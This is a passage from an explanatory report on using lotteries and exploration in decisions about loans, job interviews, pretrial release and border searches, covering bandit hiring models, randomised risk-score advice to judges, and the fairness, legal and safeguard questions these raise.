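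The Bosnian results are the clearest evidence of harm. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Access to Microcredit to Encourage Business Start-up and Participant Welfare*, the loans led to more small businesses but no increase in household income over 14 months. Less educated households cut their weekly spending on food at home by 15%, apparently because the loan alone wasn't enough to start a business. Young people aged 16 to 19 were 9 percentage points less likely to be in school, and 19 points less likely if the head of the household had only a primary education. Some of these households may have been making sacrifices for a business that would raise their income later, but the lost schooling could do lasting harm.

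Average effects can also hide serious harm to the minority who default. In the Nigerian survey, 23% of borrowers had defaulted and lost access to further loans from the company. The trial can't show how defaulting affected them, because nobody knows which refused applicants would have defaulted and could serve as a comparison. Burlando and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. When the lender told overdue borrowers that they could borrow again if they repaid, the messages did not increase repayment on average and may have made the borrowers more stressed and less financially secure.

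## Hiring and pretrial release

Employers and courts rarely choose at random whom to interview or release. Researchers have instead tested a bandit rule on one firm's past job applications, and have randomised the advice that judges receive while leaving the decisions to the judges.

### Résumés at a Fortune 500 firm

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) analyses 88,666 applications that a large American company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm had about 200 applicants per opening. Its recruiters rejected 95% of them after reading their résumés, and about 10% of the people it interviewed were hired. The researchers count an applicant as good if an interview would have led to an offer that the applicant accepted.

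Firms commonly train a model once on past hiring and leave it unchanged. Such a model cannot learn from its mistakes, so Li and colleagues tested two that keep learning. Both start with the results of 2,617 interviews from 2016 and 2017. From January 2018, the models choose applicants in rounds of 100, add the results to their training data and update their predictions. Each model picks as many people per month as the recruiters did.

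- The **updating model** is a logistic regression that predicts each applicant's chance of being hired and picks the highest predictions. This is the greedy rule. On the initial data, it ranked an interviewee who was hired above one who was not 64% of the time.
- The **upper-confidence-bound model** starts with the same predictions but adds a bonus for uncertainty.

The bonus depends on how unusual the applicant is:

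score = p̂(x) + 1.96 × √[ (x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄) ],  V = Σ (xⱼ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)ᵀ

Here x is the applicant's list of features, x̄ is the average list, and p̂(x) is the predicted chance of being hired. The matrix V adds up how much the features vary among the people in the training data. The bonus is largest for applicants whose features few past interviewees shared.

Suppose the training data cover 2,500 interviews, 100 of them with theatre graduates, and the model's only feature is whether the applicant is a theatre graduate. The square root is 0.098 for a theatre graduate and 0.004 for anyone else. A theatre graduate with a predicted chance of 5% scores 24%, and an applicant from another field with a predicted chance of 20% scores 21%, so the theatre graduate gets the interview. After 300 more interviews with theatre graduates, their bonus falls from 19 points to 9. If their predicted chance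 is still 5%, the other applicant now ranks first.

### Who would have got an interview

The table shows whom each method chose from the applications of 2018 and 2019.

| Chosen by | Asian | White | Black or Hispanic | Women | Share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all applicants) | 58% | 29% | 13% | 34% | unknown |
| Recruiters | 57% | 34% | 9% | 34% | 10% |
| Updating model | 56% | 40% | 4% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
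| Upper-confidence-bound model | 43% | 33% | 24% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

Both models chose applicants estimated to be about three times as likely to be hired as the recruiters' picks. But the updating model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the upper-confidence-bound model more than doubled it. The second model was not designed to seek diversity, but it gave Black and Hispanic applicants slightly larger exploration bonuses on average, partly because the firm had interviewed few of them.

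The models' features included race, ethnicity and gender. When the researchers removed these, 14% of the applicants chosen by the upper-confidence-bound model were Black or Hispanic, and the Asian share rose to 63%. The estimated share of selected applicants who would be hired fell slightly. Being Asian is common in this applicant pool, so including that feature had kept Asian applicants' exploration bonuses low. Without it, their backgrounds appeared more distinctive.

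Li and colleagues also tried a quota, which made the updating model match the mix of the applicant pool within every 100 applications. The estimated share hired fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters' share. The researchers attribute the drop to timing, because the quota forced the model to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant per round, whether that round had several strong candidates or none.

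### Judging applicants whom nobody interviewed

The racial and gender mix in the table is exact, because the firm has these details for every applicant. The models' hiring rates are estimates, because recruiters had rejected many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues estimated these rates in three ways.

The researchers built a model that imitates the recruiters and compared it with the other two among interviewed applicants. The recruiters' model and the upper-confidence-bound model disagreed about whether many applicants belonged in the top half. Of those whom only the recruiters' model placed there, 6% were hired, compared with 17% of those whom only the upper-confidence-bound model placed there. This comparison doesn't require guesses about missing outcomes, but it could be unfair to the recruiters, whose main skill might be weeding out hopeless applicants before the interview.

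The 32% and 27% in the table come from inverse probability weighting, which uses the estimated chance that recruiters would interview someone with the same features. Suppose the model picks 50 theatre graduates, and recruiters interview 10% of such applicants. If they interviewed five of the 50 and the firm hired one, that hire counts ten times, so the estimated hiring rate is 10 in 50, or 20%.

Without a lottery, Li and colleagues had to assume that outcomes were missing at random and that each applicant the models picked had some chance of being interviewed. If the recruiters had spotted the one excellent theatre graduate among the 50, the true rate would be 2%. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely because recruiters never meet applicants at this stage and mostly see the same standardised information as the models. But recruiters also see some details that the models don't, such as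 the applicant's university.

Applications went to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency granted 50% more interviews than one at the 25th. If recruiters were using valuable hidden information, the strict ones should have chosen better people. But the strict recruiters' interviewees were no more likely to be hired, which supports the assumption behind the reweighting that recruiters weren't using such information.

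The same differences show what happens to applicants who get an interview only because their recruiter is lenient. Among these applicants, 8.5% of those with above-median scores from the upper-confidence-bound model were hired, compared with 6.3% of those with lower scores. The standard errors are 2.6 and 1.2 percentage points, so this gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence that recruiters missed good applicants therefore comes mainly from the other two methods.

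The number of openings is another reason not to take the estimated hiring rates literally. The 39,947 applications from 2018 and 2019 were for about 200 openings, and the firm made roughly 200 hires from 2,275 interviews. If 27% of those interviews had led to a job, it would have hired over 600 people. Because openings are limited, the real gain would be needing fewer interviews to fill each job.

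### What the hiring study leaves open

Li and colleagues tested the models on historical data, so the models had no influence on whom the firm interviewed. This limited what the models could learn. If a model picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it could add only those five outcomes to its training data. Neither model showed signs of learning over the 16 months. In simulations where the quality of Black applicants rose steadily, the upper-confidence-bound model detected the change much sooner than the updating model. When the researchers lowered a minority group's quality instead, the upper-confidence-bound model chose far fewer applicants from that group.

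Being hired is also an imperfect measure of job performance. Interviewers' biases affect the outcome that the models learn to predict, which is the label bias problem again. The researchers had performance ratings for only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period. Among hired people with ratings, those whom recruiters would have been most likely to interview were less likely to get a top rating. The upper-confidence-bound score had no clear relation to ratings, though people with higher scores were promoted more often. All these people had passed the interviews, so the figures are weak evidence about other applicants.

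The exploration bonus is not random, so it does not produce an unbiased hiring rate either. To find out how good its rejected applicants are, the firm would need to interview some of them at random. If it interviewed 200 and 5% were good enough to hire, the standard error of that rate would be 1.5 percentage points. The interviews would take up interviewers' time, but they would also show directly whether recruiters choose better than chance.

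### Randomising the advice to judges

Randomised decisions are hardest to defend in pretrial release. Defendants awaiting trial have not been convicted, and a court that jailed some of them at random would take away their freedom without learning how they would have behaved if released. Releasing people at random would supply the missing data on outcomes, but the court would be accountable for any crimes they committed.

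Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, instead randomised the advice given to judges. At a first hearing, a judge chooses between a signature bond (a signed promise to return for trial) and cash bail, which the defendant must pay to go home. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a violent one, and comes with a recommendation to the judge.

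*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang et al., 2020) reports a trial in which a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival and staff gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only if the number was even. The judge could follow or ignore its advice. The researchers call this the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions, although the Manhattan Bail Project and the Philadelphia Bail Experiment had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

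The early data cover 1,891 people. The judge gave signature bonds to 74.8% of those judged without the score and 74.4% of those judged with it. There was some sign that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but the overall effect on decisions and on later arrests was close to zero.

### What random advice reveals

A judge can err in two ways, by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime or by demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Only the first error can be observed. Some people pay their bail and go home, and 110 of the 481 people with cash bail were arrested for a new crime, but their records don't show what they would have done on a signature bond.

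Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove that random advice still reveals how much both errors change. Because staff gave out the score at random, the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond is the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people when the score is available, the number who face unnecessary cash bail must fall by the same amount. In symbols, with FP for the share who get unnecessary bail and TN for the share who rightly get a signature bond,

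FP(with score) − FP(without) = TN(without) − TN(with)

One line of this step has its sign reversed in the published article, but the article's theorem is correct, and the equation in the longer 2024 version is too.

The next table applies the result to the counts that Imai and colleagues published, using arrest for a new crime as the outcome.

| On a signature bond, the person would | Judge gives a signature bond | Judge demands cash bail |
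|---|---|---|
| be arrested for a new crime | **Error, visible:** 22.4% without the score, 21.3% with it | **Correct, hidden:** level unknown, up 1.1 points with the score |
| not be arrested | **Correct, visible:** 52.4% without the score, 53.1% with it | **Error, hidden:** level unknown, down 0.7 points with the score |

With the score, the judge's total error rate was 1.7 points lower, with a standard error of 3.7, so there is no good evidence that the score helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more elaborate estimator and slightly updated data. Their method assumes that defendants don't know whether the judge saw a score, and that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another. If the judge learned from the scores and applied the lesson to cases without them, the trial would understate the scores' effect.

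The total error rate remains unknown, mainly because no version of the experiment shows how people would behave on a signature bond if the judge would give them cash bail with or without the score. Without the score, the judge demanded cash bail from 25.2% of people. The judge was wrong in 22.4% of cases if all of these people would have been arrested on a signature bond, and in 47.6% if none would have been.

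### Could the score replace the judge?

A judge decided every case in the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues can calculate bounds for a policy of following the score alone. Among the 943 people whose scores the judge did not see, the PSA recommended cash bail for 344 and the judge required it for 238. The judge gave a signature bond to 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail, so their outcomes under that bond are known. The uncertainty comes from the 89 people for whom the judge required cash and the score recommended a signature bond, because their outcomes under a signature bond are unknown. Data from the group whose scores the judge saw narrow the bounds.

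The score alone would impose more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. For new crimes, the judge's decisions are better if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. At lower weights, the data don't show which is better, and the score alone was never clearly better. The researchers ran the same test on Llama 3, an early open language model far behind current ones, and it was also harsher than the judge. It was given only the PSA's inputs, while the judge also had a police affidavit and sometimes heard from the lawyers.

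### Utah, where the advice changed decisions

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial of the PSA, with 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The judges there were much harsher than the score, unlike the judge in Dane County, who was more lenient than it. They released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they were not given the score and 23.6% when they were. Even with the score, in 46% of all cases they required cash bail from someone the score recommended releasing.

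The researchers' published tables allow the same calculation as in Dane County. The share of people whom judges released without bail and who were arrested again within two years rose from about 2.2% to 3.0%. The share released without bail and not arrested again rose from 16.1% to 20.6%. The score cut unnecessary cash bail by about 4.5 percentage points and increased releases followed by a new arrest by about 0.8 points. This is an improvement if an unnecessary cash bail is at least a fifth as bad as a release followed by an arrest.

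To say more than this, Imai and colleagues have to assume that outcomes are missing at random given everything the judge saw. The assumption is more plausible in Utah than elsewhere because judges there decided from files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files. They used a language model's internal representation of each police affidavit to adjust for what the officer had written. The assumption lets them estimate how each defendant would fare under each decision. This matters because some defendants would be arrested again with or without cash bail, so requiring it of them would not prevent a new arrest.

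### What a lottery would add

A court can learn from randomised advice only about people whose treatment the advice changes. In Dane County, the score left the share of signature bonds almost unchanged. Among the people who faced cash bail without the score, the proportion who would have been arrested if given a signature bond could be anything from 0 to 97%, even before allowing for sampling error. In Utah, where the score changed over 5% of decisions, the range is still 1% to 95%. These bounds rest on the same reasoning as those from lenient and strict loan officers, and they are wide because a printed recommendation changes decisions less than a different decision-maker does.

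A lottery would quickly narrow the range of possible rearrest rates. Suppose Dane County had given signature bonds to a random 48 of the 481 people who faced cash bail, and 40% of them would have been arrested again. The court would estimate that rate with a standard error of 7 percentage points. About 19 of the 48 would be arrested, compared with about 11 under cash bail. Randomising whether judges see the risk score doesn't require them to act against their own view, so a court can do it where the law requires a human to decide. It tests whether to give judges the score, but it doesn't supply representative outcomes for training a better one.

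The firm in the hiring study could use the same design. It could show recruiters the upper-confidence-bound scores for a random half of its job openings and compare how many interviews it took to fill a job in each half. It would have to randomise openings, not applicants, because people who apply for the same job compete with each other. The firm would learn whether the scores help recruiters, but not how many good applicants it rejects in either half.

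## Who bears the cost: fairness, consent and law

In the example, the 10% lottery costs the lender 6,650 and also harms some borrowers. Of the 400 extra borrowers, 110 default and end up with a debt and a worse credit record. The other 290 get a loan that the usual rules would have denied them, and repay it. Another 2,610 applicants from groups B and C would also have repaid but still get no loan. If the lender recovers its loss through higher prices, the 6,000 borrowers in group A pay about 1.11 extra each.

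The costs fall on different people in other settings.

| Decision | Institution | Person chosen by chance | Person passed over | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Bad loans | Gets a loan, and perhaps a debt he can't repay | No loan, as before | Other borrowers, if prices rise |
| Search or audit | Staff time, fewer finds | Usually innocent, gains nothing | Avoids a search, even if guilty | The public, if offenders get through |
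| Interview | Interviewers' time | Gets a chance of a job | May lose a place | Teams waiting for a new colleague |
| Release before trial | Blame for new crimes | Goes home | Stays in jail | Victims of new crimes |

A loan lottery can add borrowers without taking loans away from anyone. Searches and interviews usually have a fixed budget, so each person chosen at random takes the place of someone staff would have chosen. This harms a job applicant who loses an interview but benefits a smuggler who avoids a search.

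### Like cases and unlike treatment

Two applicants from group B submit identical forms, and the lottery gives only one of them a loan. Chien and colleagues think people may accept this in lending, but warn that in predicting reoffending it may violate the constitutional right to equal treatment.

The usual reply is that the lender has no evidence to separate the two applicants, so equal chances are the fairest treatment available. Refusing both would also treat them alike, although each has an 80% chance of repaying. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff, quoted by Bernard Harcourt in *Randomization in Criminal Justice* (Harcourt, Harel and colleagues, 2009), accepts lotteries only where there is no other practicable or morally acceptable way to share out a benefit or burden. A lottery within group B could meet that test, but randomly rejecting safe applicants from group A would not, because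 the lender has good evidence about them.

Chance also affects many decisions already. The lenient loan officer approved twice as many applicants as the strict one, so an applicant's prospects depended on which officer handled the application. Michael O'Hear, one of Harcourt's critics in the same collection, makes the same point about American criminal justice, where much depends on which judge, prosecutor and public defender a person gets. He finds random selection more convincing for police investigations than for sentencing, because judges explain their sentences in public and higher courts can review them. A lottery would end that explanation and review, but less would be lost in police investigations because police rarely explain whom they chose to investigate.

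Another critic, Alice Ristroph, objects that a lottery is chosen, whereas some chance is unavoidable. If reason can only narrow a punishment to a range, she asks, why not impose the minimum? For searches, her argument suggests leaving people alone when officers have no grounds to choose between them. It helps the lender less, because neither refusing nor lending is clearly milder for an applicant who might default.

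### Using people to learn about others

A borrower who was approved by lottery and then defaults suffers partly so that the lender can make better decisions about other people, and he never agreed to that. Chien and colleagues list poor credit, job insecurity and unnecessary medical tests among the harms of random approval in lending, hiring and disease screening.

But a lender that refuses all of group B without knowing its default rate also risks harming people. If the true rate were 10%, it would wrongly refuse 2,700 of every 10,000 applicants, and its records would never show the mistake. The lottery exposes 400 people to a risk, but it gives the lender an estimate of the default rate. This argument for the lottery becomes much weaker once the lender has that estimate, which is a good reason to end the lottery then. The argument also doesn't settle who should carry the risk, and a customs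 lottery places nearly all of it on innocent travellers.

Lenders can ask for consent, and applicants can decline a loan. But Chien and colleagues point out that applicants may take an offer as a sign that the lender expects them to repay, and so accept loans they would otherwise have avoided. A lender could tell group B applicants that it normally refuses people like them and that about one in five would default. Some would then decline, so the lottery would measure the default rate only among those who still accepted.

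Searches meant to measure how many people carry contraband cannot rely on consent, because smugglers would refuse and the estimate would be far too low. The justification for these searches has to come from public rules that apply to everyone.

### Exploring among unfamiliar groups

Bandit rules that reward uncertainty choose people partly because the institution knows little about them. Suppose customs officers have searched 5,000 travellers from one country and found contraband on 150 of them (3%), and searched 50 from another and found it on one (2%). If the rule adds one standard error to each rate, the first country scores 3.2% and the second 4.0%. Officers would then search travellers from the second country first, and about 98% of them would be innocent.

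In the hiring study, the same kind of bonus more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants chosen for interview. Unfamiliar applicants benefited because an interview is an opportunity. Loans fall in between, because they can help borrowers but harm those who default. Chien and colleagues tested a lottery that gives better odds to applicants with lower predicted chances of repaying. It often reached a wrongly excluded group faster than a lottery with equal odds, but they warn that it also places more of the harm on the people most likely to default.

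For searches, a flat lottery avoids singling out small groups, but data on those groups accumulates slowly. If 1,000 people a year arrive from the second country and the service searches 1.2% of all travellers at random, it will search about 12 of them.

### Harcourt's case for random searches

Harcourt argues in a 2009 essay that when evidence and principle don't settle a decision, officials should draw lots instead of guessing. He would have the tax authority choose which returns to audit by a lottery of social security numbers, and have airports search either everyone or passengers chosen at random.

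The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and courts usually require "individualized suspicion". In *Randomization and the Fourth Amendment*, Harcourt and Meares (2011) argue that suspicion is a probability between 0 and 1, and that courts never say how much they require. In a survey of 166 federal judges, 96 thought reasonable suspicion meant 40% certainty or less, while others put it at 50% or at 60% and above.

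They add that police mostly suspect people for traits that many others share, such as being young and male or having a bulge in a pocket. They therefore argue that once a group is suspicious enough to search, officers should use a neutral method to choose whom to search within it. In one of their examples, police stop every tenth passer-by in five neighbourhoods with different incomes. The courts would then judge the whole programme by its hit rate.

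Harcourt and Meares argue that random police stops would spread the burden on innocent people more evenly. The obvious objection is that police should leave innocent people alone, but Harcourt and Meares answer that innocent people already bear this burden, and that most of them are young men in poor areas. New York police stopped and frisked 531,159 people in 2008, and about 90% of those stops led to no arrest or summons.

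That answer works only if random stops replace targeted ones. In *Hassle*, Bambauer (2015) measures the burden on innocent people by their chance of being searched or seized. In the border example, searches based on suspicion reach 2.0% of innocent travellers. The random checks raise this to 3.2%, so the average innocent traveller is worse off in exchange for an estimate of how many smugglers get through.

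Whether selection is neutral also depends on where police set up roadblocks. Harcourt and Meares concede that if every roadblock were in a Black neighbourhood, the arrests would still be skewed by race. Benin (2013) applied their model to immigration enforcement, where it seemed promising at first, but expected it to run into problems.

### Deterrence

Offenders can avoid a predictable rule once they learn it. If an insurer investigates every claim above 5,000 and none below, fraudsters who know this will claim 4,900 and face no risk. A lottery among the smaller claims puts everyone at some risk, and publishing the odds does not reveal which claims the insurer will pick. A rule such as "every tenth car" is easier to evade than a lottery because a smuggler can count cars.

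A small lottery may still not deter a fraudster who calculates the expected loss. Suppose the insurer checks 5% of small claims, and anyone caught making a false claim of 4,900 loses that amount and pays a penalty of 20,000. The expected loss is 1,245, well below the 4,900 gained if the claim isn't checked. The insurer would have to check about 20% of small claims to make the fraud unprofitable. But it would see from a 5% lottery that fraud had moved below the limit, and could then change its rule.

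Harcourt also argues that profiling can increase crime. Suppose police move searches from a large group with a low offending rate to a small group with a high one. The small group's offences fall only from 100 to 90, because its members have few alternatives. The large group notices that the police have gone, and its offences rise from 180 to 198. Total crime goes up by 8, although the hit rate of searches has probably improved. If the small group responded strongly enough, total crime would fall instead. Harcourt says that no data exist on how each group responds. If so, we can't be confident that profiling reduces crime, or that random searches deter more.

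The evidence that unpredictability itself deters is thin. Harcourt cites experiments by Baker, Harel and Kugler in which uncertain penalties seemed to deter better than fixed ones, but the uncertainty was about the size of the punishment. The IRS study of audits found large effects on other taxpayers but did not test whether random audits deter more than targeted ones.

### Random stops under the Fourth Amendment

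In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), a patrolman had pulled a car over to check its papers because he "saw the car in the area and wasn't answering any complaints". The U.S. Supreme Court held that police may not stop a car just to check licence and registration unless they reasonably suspect that the driver is unlicensed, the car is unregistered or someone in it has broken the law.

The opinion in Delaware v. Prouse calls discretionary traffic stops random, but the patrolman chose the car on a whim, and no one could have calculated its chance of being stopped. The Court objected to this "unbridled discretion" and left states free to develop spot checks that limit it, such as questioning all traffic at a roadblock. In a concurrence, which is not part of the Court's holding, Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Powell, assumed that stopping every tenth car would also be acceptable.

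The majority also doubted that spot checks would deter an unlicensed driver who was willing to risk an accident or a traffic stop. Justice Rehnquist, in dissent, replied that the Court had no data to support this. He mocked the idea that a stop becomes reasonable if police impose it on everyone, comparing it to the saying that misery loves company.

The U.S. Supreme Court has been more willing to allow checkpoints when they serve a purpose other than ordinary crime control. In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), it upheld sobriety checkpoints where officials chose the sites under guidelines and officers stopped every vehicle. It had already upheld immigration checkpoints near the border in 1976.

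In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down the city's drug roadblocks, despite an arrest rate of 9%, because their primary purpose was indistinguishable from general crime control. According to the Court's opinion, police stopped 1,161 vehicles at six roadblocks in 1998 and arrested 104 people, 55 of them for drug crimes. *Divided Supreme Court Upholds Motorists' Privacy Rights* explains that the majority contrasted this purpose with policing the border and keeping roads safe. Harcourt and Meares proposed judging such roadblocks by their hit rate, but that is not the law.

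These cases still govern random stops. They give a lottery strong legal support at the border, where the government already runs random checks. A lottery could probably also pick vehicles for a sobriety or licence check under written rules. But these cases allow only brief stops without suspicion, and a full search usually needs more justification. Searching random drivers far from the border to estimate how many carry drugs would probably be unlawful, because the estimate would serve ordinary crime control.

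### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

Chien and colleagues note that random decisions are harder to justify to the individual. How much harder depends on the design. If an applicant fails the scorecard because of a short job history and then loses a lottery for a second chance, the short job history is still the reason for the refusal. But if the lender randomly refuses some applicants who pass its scorecard, the true reason is the draw, not any fact about the applicant. An American lender that copied First Macro Bank's design would face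 this difficulty.

A bandit's model changes as outcomes arrive, so the lender has to keep the version used for each decision to give accurate reasons for it. The Act also forbids discrimination by race, sex and religion, among other grounds, so a lender generally can't raise a racial group's odds of approval merely because it has little data on that group.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. It does the same for systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the amended text, which covers the duties that follow from this classification.

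Developers must manage risks, check their data for gaps and biases, keep records and allow human oversight. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also reduce the risk of a self-confirming loop, in which its biased outputs shape its future inputs. A lottery is one way to do this. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them, keep their logs and tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Lenders must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a credit-scoring system.

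These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New credit-scoring and hiring systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems already in use before that date | Only after a significant change in design |
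| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, if already in use |

A bank that puts a scorecard into service before December 2027 can keep using it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the system's design. Replacing a fixed scorecard with a bandit might well count as such a change, so a bank could delay exploration to avoid the new duties.

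The Act has a separate consent rule for testing high-risk systems on real people before release. Outside law enforcement, participants must give informed consent, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A lender that adds a lottery to a system it already uses is not obviously running such a test, so it may not need consent under this rule.

### Safeguards and what they cost

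An institution can reduce the harm to the people it selects, but most safeguards also make the estimates less informative. The next table applies four safeguards to the lender's lottery.

| Safeguard | Effect | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the clear-cut cases (group C) | 60 defaults instead of 110, cost 2,400 instead of 6,650 | No estimate for C or for all applicants |
| Lend 20 instead of 100 | Cost falls to 1,330 if default rates stay the same | Measures repayment of small loans only |
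| Write off the debts of lottery borrowers who default | Caps each borrower's loss | Borrowers who know this may repay less |
| Stop lending to C once its repayment rate is clearly below break-even | About 31 loans to C instead of 100, and 35 fewer defaults | C's repayment rate known only to within 37 points |

The third safeguard costs the lender less than it seems to, because the example already assumes that the lender loses the full 100 on a default. Keeping the default off the credit record would protect the borrower further but would hide the risk from other lenders. The fourth safeguard uses the confidence sequence described earlier, and it works only if outcomes arrive quickly.

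Searches need a limit per person too. If each border crossing carries a 1.2% chance of a random check, someone who crosses 50 times a year has a 45% chance of being checked at least once. The service could give frequent travellers lower odds on each crossing and weight their results more heavily to compensate. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023), in *Search and Seizure Budgets*, propose capping the total number of searches and seizures that police may carry out in a given period. If random searches counted towards the cap, they would have to replace other searches, which would limit the total burden on innocent people.

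Harcourt and Meares propose compensating people who are searched without result, but only if the programme's hit rate falls below a legal minimum. If the minimum were 5% and a checkpoint found something on 6 of 200 people, the police would pay the other 194. This gives police a reason to avoid pointless programmes. Harcourt and Meares admit that it might also attract people to checkpoints for the money, and send more of the payments to rich areas, where searches may find less. A threshold makes little sense for a lottery designed to measure rare violations, since almost every search will find nothing. In the border example, paying 20 dollars to each innocent traveller searched would cost about 240,000 dollars a year, which the service could treat as part of the cost of the estimate.

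Someone outside the team that runs the lottery should check it. A review board could approve the odds, the exclusions and the stopping rule before the first draw, and monitor harm to each group as results come in. Publishing the odds would let outsiders compare them with the number of people selected. Such a check revealed that the account officer in the Philippines had changed the bank's random assignments.

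### A guarantee for people the lender turns down

A lottery gives a refused applicant only a random chance of approval. Chien and colleagues compare it with recourse, in which the lender tells the applicant what to change to get approved next time. They also test a guarantee that the lender will approve anyone who makes those changes, even if it has since retrained its model. Without the guarantee, 20% to 36% of the recommended changes no longer led to approval in two of their settings.

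The simulations again start with a model that wrongly excludes one group. The lender sees 100 new applicants in each of 12 periods, and refused applicants can apply again. The lottery approves 1% of refused applications. The table compares a setting where the recommended changes improve people's real chances of repaying with one where the changes mostly improve the score.

| Method | Excluded group approved: changes help repayment | Excluded group approved: changes mostly raise the score |
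|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0% | 0.4% |
| Lottery | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Recourse | 41.6% | 28.4% |
| Recourse with guarantee | 38.2% | 34.2% |
| Recourse and lottery | 53.0% | 45.3% |
| Model that never excluded the group | 58.6% | 65.5% |

Recourse gives people some control and exposes fewer of them to debts they can't repay, provided the advice is sound. When the changes helped repayment, applicants who made them were 22% less likely to have a bad outcome, compared with 3% in the second setting. In the most complex of the eight settings tested, the changes made bad outcomes more likely. The simulations also assume that everyone follows the advice, but some people can't. Recourse doesn't help applicants who would need an income beyond their reach to be approved.

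A lottery among refused applicants eventually approves people from an excluded group, but it may take a long time. If a lender refuses 100 applicants per period, one of them from the group, and the lottery approves 1% of those refused, the lender will wait 100 periods on average for its first outcome from the group.
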